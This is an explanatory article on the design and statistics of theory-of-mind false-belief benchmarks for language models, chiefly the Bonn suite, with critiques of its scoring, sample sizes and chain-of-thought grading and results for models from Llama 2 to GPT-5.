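| State the facts if asked about them, repeat the label if asked about Esther | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

A program that ignored Esther and always stated the facts would score 14 out of 16 on the opaque bag, or 87.5%. The four models in the 2024 study scored between 67% and 76% on the unaltered versions, which is better than a coin toss but worse than that program.

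The same rule would do even better on the whole suite, scoring between 89% and 92% if the classes work as Nickel and colleagues intended. The exact score depends on how many of the late-label and other-character stories give the character a true belief. Llama 3 has the best overall turn accuracy in the 2026 paper, at 87.8%. It did well on the unaltered false-belief scenes, which suggests that it does more than state facts, but turn accuracy alone can't show this.

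### What goal accuracy adds, and what it hides

Kosinski's requirement of 16 correct answers makes a model very unlikely to pass by guessing. The chance of guessing all 16 correctly is one half to the 16th power, or one in 65,536 (0.0015%).

Nickel and colleagues use this figure as the baseline for goal accuracy, and three of their four models exceeded it, with scores of 1.5% to 4.4%. That is a very low bar for models that get most single scenes right. If a model answers each scene correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all 16 right with probability p to the 16th power:

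| Accuracy on single scenes | Chance of getting all 16 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0015% |
| 74% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 98% | 72% |

Llama 2 had a turn accuracy of 74% in 2024. If its answers had been independent, its goal accuracy would have been about 0.8%, or half a version out of 68. It solved three, somewhat more than expected, but answers about the same story tend to be right or wrong together, which makes perfect runs more common.

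Goal accuracy also hides most differences between weak models, because it stays close to zero for models that score between 50% and 74% on single scenes. In the 2024 results, 37 of the 44 class scores are zero, and the authors concede that this makes it hard to tell which classes are harder. At the top of the range, goal accuracy exaggerates small improvements. If answers are independent, a rise from 90% to 98% on single questions would be enough to produce a jump like the one from 20% to 75% in Kosinski's study.

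The requirement also doesn't exclude every shortcut. If the controls work as intended, a program that always states the facts would solve all the transparent and preposition versions. Those are 12 of the 68, so its goal accuracy would be at least about 18%, four times the best score in 2024.

When a model must give 16 correct answers, one unreliable answer can decide the result. GPT-4's 11.5% error rate on one control in the popcorn story came from runs at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets a model vary its answers. For his main results, Kosinski set the temperature to 0, so GPT-4 nearly always gave its most likely answer, which was correct. The Bonn group used a temperature of 1 in 2024 and 0 in 2026, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

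Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the score. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. It averages 67% at a temperature of 1 but 75% at 0, because at 0 it always gets a question right if its chance was above 1/2. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results.

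### Scoring the false-belief scenes alone

In 2026, Nickel and colleagues based their main results on the false-belief scenes alone. With this scoring, a model that always states the facts gets zero on the unaltered class but still gets 100% on the transparent class.

The paper therefore also reports an "average treatment effect", which is a model's accuracy on an altered class minus its accuracy on the unaltered one. When the models answered without writing out any steps, Llama 3 scored 100% on the unaltered false-belief scenes and 42.9% on the transparent ones, a difference of −57 points. Vicuna's difference was +42 points, because it scored 69% on the transparent scenes and 27% on the unaltered ones. A positive difference can therefore come from failing the unaltered scenes. A model that scores 27% on those scenes also can't drop by more than 27 points.

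The difference partly reflects which plots a class includes. The uninformative-label class has four versions and the unaltered class has seven. If the three missing plots are easy, the uninformative-label class will look harder than it is. Comparing each altered version only with the unaltered version of the same plot would avoid this.

Nickel and colleagues counted a class as difficult if its drop was among the five largest for at least four of the six models. This rule is lenient. If the models ranked the ten classes at random, each class would have a one in two chance of being in any given model's top five and a 34% chance of being there for at least four models. Three or four of the ten classes would count as difficult by chance.

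### Which models count as "robust"?

The 2026 paper turns the false-belief scores into three verdicts:

- **Ostensible theory of mind:** above 50% on the unaltered class.
- **Limited robust theory of mind:** above 50% on at least five of the ten altered classes.
- **Robust theory of mind:** above 50% on all ten.

The paper concludes that only Llama 3 and DBRX, an open-weight model from Databricks, show limited robustness, both with plain answers and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps first. It defines the threshold as "above 50%" but also writes "≥ 50%" in the results, which matters because several scores are exactly 50%. The table counts the altered classes in which each model reached the threshold. Yi is an open-weight model from 01.AI.

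| Model | Plain, above 50% | Plain, at least 50% | With steps, above 50% | With steps, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mixtral | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Yi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| DBRX | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

For plain answers, the paper's conclusion doesn't follow under either reading of the 50% threshold. If a score has to be above 50%, Llama 2 and DBRX qualify and Llama 3 does not. If 50% is enough, Llama 2, Mixtral, Llama 3 and DBRX all qualify. Also requiring a pass on the unaltered class would exclude none of these four models, because they all pass it. With written steps, the stricter reading gives exactly the two models the paper names, but the looser one adds Yi. No model meets the threshold in all ten classes under any reading.

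Yi's place also depends on missing data. The researchers discarded answers in a faulty format, so Yi's score of 66.7% on automatic change is based on only six of the ten scenes, four of them correct. If the four missing scenes counted as wrong, Yi would score 40% and drop out. Discarding faulty answers makes sense for measuring what a model can work out, but it inflates the score of a model that breaks down on the hardest stories. Reporting both figures would show how much this matters.

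A more serious problem is that each class has too few scenes for the thresholds to be reliable. If every scene were a choice between two answers, a model that guessed at random would score above 50% in at least five of the ten classes about a third of the time. Under the looser reading, it would qualify about 85% of the time. The strictest verdict, which requires a score above 50% in all ten classes, would almost never go to a model that was guessing, but a model whose true accuracy was 70% in every class would earn it only 28% of the time.

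In some classes, the 50% line isn't the score a model would get by guessing. If the right answer about a character who can't read the label is "unknown", a model that guesses between the two foods scores zero.

### What 4 correct answers out of 14 can show

Each class has only 8 to 14 false-belief scenes, even before faulty answers are discarded. On the transparent class, Llama 2 answered 4 of 14 correctly, or 28.6%, and the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 55%. The interval is the range of scores on an unlimited supply of similar scenes that would be reasonably compatible with this result. Llama 2 could therefore be nearly always wrong on such scenes, or right slightly more often than not.

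The published interval matches the result of adding two right and two wrong answers, then applying the usual formula. The adjusted accuracy is 6 out of 18, or 33.3%. Its standard error, the typical size of chance error, is √(0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 18), or 11.1 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 11.6% to 55.1%.

The adjustment matters most for perfect scores. Llama 3 answered every unaltered scene correctly, so the unadjusted formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, implying that the model could never fail a scene. The paper's adjusted interval runs from 74% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the unadjusted formula on simulated scores and found that it understates uncertainty in small samples. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the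 Wilson interval, which gives 12% to 55% for Llama 2, the same as the adjusted interval, so the adjusted intervals are sound in this respect.

Each class needs enough scenes of its own, however large the whole suite is. A thousand scenes about other things don't show how well a model understands transparent bags. Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the parts of a benchmark separately, because questions from different parts are not interchangeable.

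### How many scenes would be enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one class is harder than another, and the model's true accuracies are 50% and 70%. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. A standard approximation gives the number of scenes needed in each class:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93

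The 0.6 is the average of the two accuracies, and the 0.2 is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a free program that does this kind of calculation.

With 14 scenes per class, the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in five. By the same approximation, 14 scenes would reliably distinguish 50% only from about 95%. Very large effects can still show up, such as Mixtral's drop from 13 correct answers on the unaltered scenes to one on the transparent scenes, but most differences between classes are much smaller.

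The 93 scenes also have to be independent, and the Bonn scenes are not. The two false-belief scenes from each version are the same story with the key words swapped, so a model that misreads one will often misread the other. According to Miller, every question counts in full if scores within a group are unrelated, but the whole group counts as one question if the scores always agree.

For groups of equal size, one can get the number of scenes needed by multiplying 93 by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of scenes per group and r is the correlation between their scores. With two scenes per version, the requirement grows as follows:

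| Correlation between the two scenes | Scenes needed per class | Base stories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 70 |
| 1 | 186 | 93 |

The Bonn suite has seven base stories. Even under the most favorable assumption, a suite with 47 stories, 11 classes and 16 scenes per version would have 8,272 scenes.

Using all 16 scenes narrows the reported intervals without adding any stories. For Llama 2's turn accuracy on the unaltered class, the paper reports 82%, with an interval of 74% to 89%, calculated as if the scenes were independent. If scores within a version had a correlation of only 0.2, the 16 scenes would provide as much information as four independent ones, and the interval should be about twice as wide.

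This error is common. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors typically reported for language models are 40% to 60% too small. It resamples whole questions, so that all rewordings of a question stay together. The equivalent for the Bonn suite would be to resample whole base stories, but with only seven, even this would give a rough answer. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for grouped questions also produces unreliable intervals when there is little data.

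### Comparing versions of the same plot

Pairing two versions of the same plot can reduce the number of scenes a researcher needs. Some plots are easier than others for reasons unrelated to the alteration, which adds noise to comparisons of class averages. Subtracting the opaque-bag score from the transparent-bag score for each plot removes much of that noise. Miller recommends pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies to two versions of a plot. If scores on matching scenes had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would roughly halve the number of scenes needed.

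Pairing can't make up for having only a few plots, though. A cautious test counts each plot once and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result as consistent as the one observed. The program by Chandrahas does this for small samples by checking every possible combination of rises and falls. If a model did worse on the altered version of all seven plots, the probability would be 2 ÷ 2⁷, or 1.6%, which meets the usual 5% standard. No result from a single model could meet that standard in three of the classes, because they have too few versions. The lowest possible value is 6.3% for the preposition and automatic-change classes, which have five versions each, and 12.5% for the uninformative-label class, which has four.

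The number of comparisons makes matters worse. Six models, ten altered classes and two ways of prompting give 120 differences from the unaltered class. At the 5% standard, about six of them would look real even if no alteration had any effect. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking could be due to chance. In the Bonn suite, a similar correction for just the ten classes of one model would require a p-value below 0.5% for the clearest difference. Seven plots can't produce a p-value that low even if all of them move in the same direction, but nine could.

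Testing more models on the same seven plots can show that many models have trouble with these stories, but the cause might still be an odd sentence in two or three of them. Asking each model the same question repeatedly doesn't rule this out either, since it only reduces the noise in the model's answers.

### Grading the written steps

With chain-of-thought prompting, a program compares the chain of beliefs that the model writes, one per sentence, with the Bonn annotations. The main measure is a yes-or-no grade that the 2026 paper calls the proper-subsequence rule. A model passes if it gives the right beliefs in the right order, though it may leave out repetitions.

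The program starts with the first entry in both chains. If the entries match, it moves forward in both. If they don't match but the accepted chain is only repeating its previous entry, it skips that repetition. Otherwise the model fails. To pass, the model's chain must have no entries left over, and its last belief must match the last accepted one. Here are two chains for Esther's opaque bag:

| Sentence | Accepted belief | Chain that passes | Chain that fails |
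|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Esther finds the bag | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2. It holds sweets | unknown | (left out) | sweets |
| 3. Its label says "vegetables" | unknown | (left out) | sweets |
| 4. She does not open it | unknown | (left out) | sweets |
| 5. She reads the label | vegetables | vegetables | vegetables |

In the passing chain, the first "unknown" matches. The program then compares "vegetables" with the second accepted "unknown", finds no match, and skips that "unknown" as a repetition. It also skips the third and fourth, then matches "vegetables" with the fifth entry. In the failing chain, the program compares "sweets" with the same three repetitions and skips them. The next accepted entry, "vegetables", doesn't match "sweets" and isn't a repetition, so the chain fails.

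The rule is stricter about additions than omissions. A model that writes "unknown" five times before "vegetables" fails, even though it made no mistake about Esther. Timing counts only if the model writes out every step. A model that has Esther believe "vegetables" a sentence too early fails if it lists all five beliefs, but passes if it lists only "unknown, vegetables". The published code also has a gap. If a character's belief changes and later changes back, a chain that stops before the first change still passes, because its last belief matches the character's final one.

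Nickel and colleagues also tried measures that give partial credit. One takes the longest series of beliefs that appears in both chains in the same order and divides its length by the length of the model's chain. The failing chain shares "unknown, vegetables" with the accepted one, so it scores two out of five. Another compares the changes from one belief to the next. Here the failing chain scores zero, because the accepted chain never goes from "unknown" to "sweets" or from "sweets" to "vegetables".

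### Do correct steps lead to correct answers?

The paper measures the link between steps and answers with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is 1 if correct steps always come with correct answers and wrong steps with wrong answers, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a model's answers to 100 scenes divide up like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
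| **Correct steps** | 40 | 10 |
| **Wrong steps** | 15 | 35 |

To get phi, one multiplies the two cells where steps and answer agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (40 × 35 − 10 × 15) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 55 × 45) ≈ 0.50

Nickel and colleagues call a model faithful to its reasoning if phi is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. Across their six models, phi ranges from 0.31 for Yi to 0.58 for Llama 3. Yi and Vicuna (0.34) miss the threshold, but they conclude that all six models are faithful to some degree.

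Part of this correlation comes from the grading rule. A chain passes only if its last belief is correct, and the question asks for that belief. A model with a passing chain can therefore give a wrong answer only by contradicting what it just wrote. A high phi may mostly show that models copy their last step into the answer. Easy stories would also raise phi, since a model is likely to get both the steps and the answer right.

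The paper's second check is for what it calls a placebo effect. It splits the scenes by whether the model's steps were correct and tests whether chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy even where they were wrong. If it did, something other than correct reasoning about the character must have helped. This check is useful, but it still compares scenes that may differ in difficulty. A more direct test would change one belief in the model's written steps, say from "unknown" to "sweets", let the model continue from there, and see whether its answer changes.

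## Which classes have models failed, and does reasoning help?

The first results for the Bonn suite, from 2024, are now mostly of historical interest. Four open-weight models answered the scenes without writing out any reasoning steps. Vicuna got 58% of individual scenes right, Mixtral 68%, Yi 73% and Llama 2 74%. Llama 2 and Yi each answered all 16 scenes correctly in three of the 68 versions (4.4%), Mixtral did so in one, and Vicuna in none.

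All four models had their lowest turn accuracy, between 39% and 54%, on automatic change, the class with the ripening mangoes. Nickel and colleagues thought the class was hard because a model has to work through several steps to predict what Charlie expects. They suggested chain-of-thought prompting as an especially promising remedy.

Their 2026 results point to a different problem, because automatic change lowered scores less on the false-belief scenes than on the class's other scenes, which ask about the facts or about a character whose belief is true. On the false-belief scenes, models answering without written steps averaged 56%, the third-highest score among the ten altered classes, compared with 67% in the unaltered stories. The published percentages imply that the models got about 67% of the other scenes right, compared with 88% in the unaltered stories. Written steps, the suggested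 remedy, lowered the average on the false-belief scenes to 44%.

### Six models, with and without written steps

For the 2026 tests, Nickel and colleagues added two models from 2024, Llama 3 and DBRX. The six models have between 33 and 132 billion parameters. Each answered the scenes directly, then again after writing down the protagonist's belief sentence by sentence. The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief scenes, ordered from the largest gain to the largest loss. The last column counts the models whose scores rose or fell when they wrote out steps.

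| Class | Direct answer | With written steps | Models up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy testimony | 36.1% | 61.1% | 6 / 0 |
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% | 4 / 1 |
| Unrelated information | 66.7% | 78.6% | 3 / 1 |
| Other character's belief | 71.5% | 77.1% | 4 / 1 |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% | 3 / 2 |
| Late label | 45.9% | 50.4% | 2 / 2 |
| Induction | 50.8% | 51.9% | 2 / 2 |
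| Uninformative label | 35.4% | 27.1% | 1 / 4 |
| Preposition | 32.9% | 24.2% | 1 / 4 |
| Automatic change | 55.7% | 43.6% | 0 / 4 |
| Sentiment | 37.6% | 25.5% | 1 / 4 |

When the models answered directly, they averaged below 40% on five of the ten altered classes. Only two classes, unrelated information and the other character's belief, were about as easy as the unaltered stories.

Writing out reasoning steps helped the models less than the top of the table suggests. Converting the percentages back into counts gives 393 correct answers out of 784 when the models answered directly and 423 when they wrote out steps, a gain of 30. Unaltered stories accounted for 17 of these, although they make up only a tenth of the scenes, and untrustworthy testimony accounted for another 17. Across the other nine classes, the models got four fewer answers right with steps. The gap between unaltered and altered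 stories therefore almost doubled, from 21 percentage points to 40.

The effect also varied by model. Each cell in the next table shows a model's accuracy on the false-belief scenes, first with direct answers and then with steps.

| Class | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mixtral | Yi | Llama 3 | DBRX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62 → 77 | 27 → 82 | 93 → 79 | 43 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 79 → 100 |
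| Transparent container | 29 → 29 | 69 → 54 | 7 → 36 | 43 → 29 | 43 → 57 | 43 → 57 |
| Preposition | 20 → 0 | 40 → 30 | 20 → 20 | 60 → 30 | 20 → 40 | 38 → 25 |
| Uninformative label | 13 → 0 | 38 → 25 | 50 → 25 | 25 → 13 | 25 → 38 | 63 → 63 |
| Late label | 54 → 62 | 33 → 75 | 43 → 43 | 38 → 23 | 43 → 43 | 64 → 57 |
| Other character's belief | 64 → 71 | 67 → 78 | 69 → 85 | 57 → 50 | 93 → 93 | 79 → 86 |
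| Automatic change | 60 → 40 | 38 → 25 | 60 → 30 | 67 → 67 | 50 → 50 | 60 → 50 |
| Unrelated information | 57 → 86 | 50 → 36 | 64 → 100 | 64 → 64 | 100 → 100 | 64 → 86 |
| Induction | 55 → 36 | 64 → 45 | 50 → 50 | 36 → 55 | 67 → 92 | 33 → 33 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | 33 → 58 | 0 → 50 | 50 → 67 | 33 → 67 | 67 → 75 | 33 → 50 |
| Sentiment | 50 → 21 | 36 → 36 | 14 → 0 | 46 → 31 | 50 → 57 | 29 → 7 |

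Llama 3 had the best overall score, 62.5% when it answered directly and 69.9% when it reasoned step by step, and reasoning did not lower its score in any class. Reasoning raised Yi's score on the unaltered scenes from 6 out of 14 to 14, but lowered its score in the five classes based on Ullman's alterations from 27 out of 59 to 18.

Each class has so few scenes that no single model's drop has a 95% interval excluding zero, though six of the gains do. The evidence that reasoning steps do harm is that several models' scores fell in the same class. The pattern is most consistent for automatic change, where four models' scores fell and none rose.

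### Why would written steps make an answer worse?

Nickel and colleagues suggest that intermediate written steps give a model helpful structure, but may reduce the weight its final answer gives to an early detail that changes how the rest of the story should be read. For example, if the story says near the start that Charlie cannot read, the model has to keep track of that fact through several steps before it answers.

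This explanation fits only some of the results. Nickel and colleagues list six classes in which an early detail changes what the protagonist knows, expects or can understand. Reasoning in steps lowered the average score in three of these (uninformative label, automatic change and sentiment) and raised it in the other three (late label, induction and untrustworthy testimony). The printed sentiment story is also a poor example of an early detail, because it doesn't mention Esther's taste in sweets until the sixth of its eight sentences.

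Sentence order may also explain the failures in the sentiment class. In the unaltered story, the reader learns that the bag holds sweets before Esther reads the label, so the label comes last. In the gift-box story, the reader learns about the licorice after Esther has concluded that she is getting truffles. A model that updates Esther's belief with every new fact would answer "vegetables" in the first story, which is right, and "licorice" in the second, which is wrong. The published scores do not include the wrong answers, so they cannot confirm this.

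The prompt might also have contributed. The 2024 prompt included a worked example in which Sam reads the label "bananas" on an opaque box and believes that the box holds bananas. The 2026 prompts also included an example to show the format. If it told a similar story, writing out steps could have led models to copy its pattern, in which the character knows nothing until she reads the label and then believes it. Yi's results fit this explanation, but the large gains on untrustworthy testimony do not.

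Steps also lowered some scores on the control scenes. Over all 16 scenes per version, four of the six models did slightly worse with steps than without. This is less surprising, because the steps record what the protagonist believes, while the question in half of the scenes is about the facts. A model that has just written "vegetables" several times may wrongly repeat it when asked what is really in the bag.

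### Do right answers follow from right steps?

Judging by the phi coefficients, correct steps and correct answers tended to occur together, most clearly in the two Llama models and least in Vicuna and Yi. Correlations were mostly smaller on the measures that give partial credit for steps. Vicuna was an exception, with the highest correlation of the six models on those measures but the second lowest on phi. The choice of grading method can therefore affect whether a model seems to follow its own steps.

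Nickel and colleagues infer that the models fail mostly because their reasoning steps are wrong, not because they ignore sensible ones. If so, better reasoning should produce better answers. The correlation supports this less than it seems to, because a model's last step is usually also its answer.

For further evidence, Nickel and colleagues compared scenes where a model's reasoning steps were correct with scenes where they were wrong. In five models, chain-of-thought prompting substantially raised accuracy only where the steps were correct. In Mixtral, it also raised accuracy where the steps were wrong, sometimes by more than where they were correct. The researchers call this a placebo effect and suggest that biases in Mixtral's steps might explain it.

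The strict grading rule may be part of the reason. It fails a chain that repeats "unknown" once too often, even if every belief in it is reasonable, so some of the Mixtral steps marked wrong may have been sound reasoning in the wrong format. Mixtral also gained the most from steps over all 16 scenes, rising from 71.5% to 78.4%, possibly because the longer format helped it read the question or state its answer properly.

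### Models trained to reason

Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not control the form of the steps these models write. They also left out commercial models so that other researchers could repeat the tests. Ian de Haan, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn of Leiden University tested both kinds of model in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since recent models may have seen the originals in training. They gave the new stories to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini and an unspecified version of Claude, which they ran with its reasoning mode on and off.

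Each story came with two questions. A model earned full marks for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half marks if its reasoning came close or if it changed its answer when asked to explain. The table gives the average score for the two questions and uses the researchers' labels for the alterations.

| Alteration | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
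|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: see-through shoe box | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1B: road sign Jake cannot read | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1C: friend says what is in the box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 1D: Jake filled and labeled the box | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 2A: flower in transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2B: flower on the containers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
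| 2C: Lin phones before moving the flower | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the five alterations other than 2A and 2B, the models that reasoned scored between 85% and 100%. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had favored the wrong word in 15 of Ullman's 16 sentences about beliefs. GPT-5's only zero on the five altered stories was on which way Jake will turn at a sign he cannot read, and the story does not determine the answer. An eighth story includes a question about the person who moved the flower, but the study gives no scores for it.

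### Two stories about a flower

Both failed alterations are transfer stories about two people, Adu and Lin. In 2A, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves it to an aquarium and leaves. In 2B, the flower starts on top of a chest and ends up on top of a suitcase. Both stories end with Adu coming back into the room and a statement that he doesn't know what happened there while he was away. The model has to say where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is.

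The appendix does not list the expected answers, but the scores imply that they are the aquarium and the suitcase. The models' wrong answers were usually the flower's first location, such as Claude's "on the chest".

That answer is defensible because the question could be about the moment before Adu looks around the room. The phrase "will look for" even favors that reading, since someone who can already see a flower doesn't need to look for it.

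The story describes the bag as transparent but not the aquarium, so the reader has to make one more small inference, that the aquarium has glass sides, as aquariums usually do. The shoe-box story, which most of the models solved, tells the reader "you can see what is inside".

Strachan and colleagues found that people also tend to give the classic answer to stories of these two types, so the answer key is open to dispute. A clearer test would ask about Adu's belief twice, before he opens the door and after he has looked around the room. A model that understood the story would change its answer, while one that had only learned the usual ending would give the first location both times. De Haan and colleagues' stories include no sentence in which Adu looks around, so they cannot show whether newer models would change their answers.

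GPT-5's half marks on 2A are also hard to interpret because the researchers asked only GPT-5 and the non-reasoning version of Claude to explain their answers, which gave those two a second chance. The other models' written reasoning already served as an explanation.

### More reliable, or newly able?

De Haan and colleagues attribute most of the progress since 2023 to models becoming more powerful in general, and part of it to reasoning. They think reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not give it a new ability to understand other minds. They base this partly on a 2025 study by Yue and others, which found that models trained to reason need fewer attempts, but mostly solve problems they could already solve before that training.

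With reasoning off, Claude earned at least half marks on all ten questions outside 2A and 2B, and full marks on four of them. With reasoning on, it earned full marks on all ten. These scores offer some support for the idea that Claude could already solve the problems but sometimes went wrong on its first attempt.

However, asking a model to explain a wrong answer can suggest to it that the answer was wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude with its reasoning mode off is not a base model, because it had the same training as the version that reasons. They had no access to Claude's base model and did not test the other systems' base models. They also tested the models differently in other ways, such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers. Finally, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

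They propose a better test, which gives a reasoning model and its base model many attempts at each problem and compares how often at least one attempt succeeds. This works well for hard mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but it would need changes for false-belief stories with two possible answers. A model that guessed at random ten times would get at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. Researchers would have to grade the explanations too, or require a correct set of answers to several versions of the same story.

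### When more reasoning favors the classic answer

An average score can hide the effect of additional reasoning. De Haan and colleagues reprint results for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable effort, on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. At low effort, it answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. At high effort, the figures were 99.5% and 28.5%. The average was 64% both times, but at high effort the model was much more likely to say that a character was mistaken, whether or not the character was. With more effort, OpenAI's o1 instead improved on true-belief questions, from 37% to 49%, while its false-belief score stayed near 98%.

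Reasoning training may encourage the same tendency. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of the transfer stories that Trott and colleagues wrote for GPT-3. The models trained to reason did better than base models overall but worse when the character had a true belief.

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the unfinished sentence was about what the character "thinks" or where the character "goes to get" the object. For example, the base 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was right about false beliefs 94% of the time with "thinks" and 54% with "goes to get". For true beliefs, it scored 19% and 90%, respectively. Training models to follow instructions weakened this effect, while training them to reason strengthened it.

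Kouwenhoven and colleagues also measured how a smaller OLMo 2 model's internal activity differed between the two wordings, then added that difference to its activity while it processed a "goes to get" sentence. This made the model better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, much as the word "thinks" does.

The word cannot fully explain the failures on the flower stories, because the models did just as badly when asked where Adu will "look for" the flower. The study also compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. The results show how reasoning training affects a model's immediate response, which the model might correct if it could write out its thoughts.

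Results on other theory-of-mind tests are mixed. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three tests. In comparisons within a model family, the ordinary models always scored higher on a test about conversations, while the reasoning models always scored higher on a broad test of beliefs, desires and emotions. On HiToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps helped on the same test, raising DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

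Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is harmful on complex problems of this kind. Some of the harm might come from their cap on response length, which was 2,048 tokens where possible, or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on HiToM were most common at that length, so the cap may have cut some of them off before R1 reached a conclusion. Making another model, Qwen3-8B, stop and answer after 1,500 tokens raised its score from 48% to 71%, which would also be expected if its longer responses were reaching the cap.

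There is better evidence that reasoning can help when the training data do not reward shortcuts. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that models could score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental patterns, and that questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable to this. They then trained models on four datasets without such patterns. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat ordinary training on example answers by 6%, and beat reinforcement learning without written reasoning by 7% on average.

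### The newest models

GPT-5 and the models tested alongside it seem to be the most recent with published scores on altered false-belief stories. Searches for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 by name found no later scores of this kind, and no results for any of these models on the Bonn suite.

Newer models have been tested on other skills. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations, lists Claude Fable at 81.9% and a group of nine people at 83.7%. The site has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. SimpleBench doesn't score questions about beliefs separately, so a model could do well on it and still fail the flower stories.

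## Does each class isolate one reasoning demand?

Scores on the Bonn suite show which altered stories models get wrong, and Nickel and colleagues also want them to show why. They wrote matched versions of each plot to "isolate the specific effects" of each kind of change. They chose the classes because they think these stories require different kinds of reasoning as part of theory of mind.

The argument relies on subtracting one score from another. Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of stories and 50% on copies in which the character can't read. If the stories differ in nothing else, the character's illiteracy accounts for the 40-point drop. Ullman's earlier *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* had a weaker requirement, that alterations respect the basic principles of theory of mind.

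A comparison like this can measure the effect of an edit without showing which demand the edit created. The Bonn group has described the same edit in two ways. In 2024, Nickel and colleagues wrote that stories with transparent containers do not require spatial reasoning, which they used to explain why Mixtral did better on them than on stories with an object on top of a container. In 2026, they put both classes in a group that requires "spatial reasoning and understanding of transparency", and concluded from the low scores that models have trouble combining theory of mind with spatial cognition.

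Their 2026 list also assigns the same demand to several classes. Late label, induction and sentiment change what the character already knows about the world, while automatic change and untrustworthy testimony change what the character knows about how things or people behave. By this list, the ten classes cover about six demands.

### Checking two classes

A drop in score shows the effect of one demand only if the two stories match in every other way and careful readers agree on both answers. The edit must add only one inference. The altered story must also require everything the original does, or subtracting the scores compares two different tasks. The table applies these conditions to Esther's transparent bag and her gift box.

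| Condition | Transparent bag | Gift box (sentiment class) |
|---|---|---|
| The wording otherwise matches | Nearly: "non-transparent" becomes "transparent", with small adjustments | No: the container, the sweets and most sentences differ |
| Readers agree on the answer | Doubtful: people often gave the classic answer to similar transfer stories | Doubtful: "unknown" is defensible |
| The edit adds one inference | No: Esther has to look, recognize the sweets and trust her eyes over the label | No: she has to reason about what her parents know, remember and intend |
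| The old demands remain | No: she is no longer mistaken | Yes: she is still mistaken |

The transparent bag fails the last condition because the unaltered story tests whether a model can attribute a mistaken belief, and the transparent version does not. A model that is poor at false beliefs can therefore score higher on the transparent version, as Vicuna did. The suite already contains a closer comparison for the transparent bag, the control scene in which Esther opens the opaque bag. She knows about the sweets in both scenes, so the right answer is the same, and only how she finds out differs.

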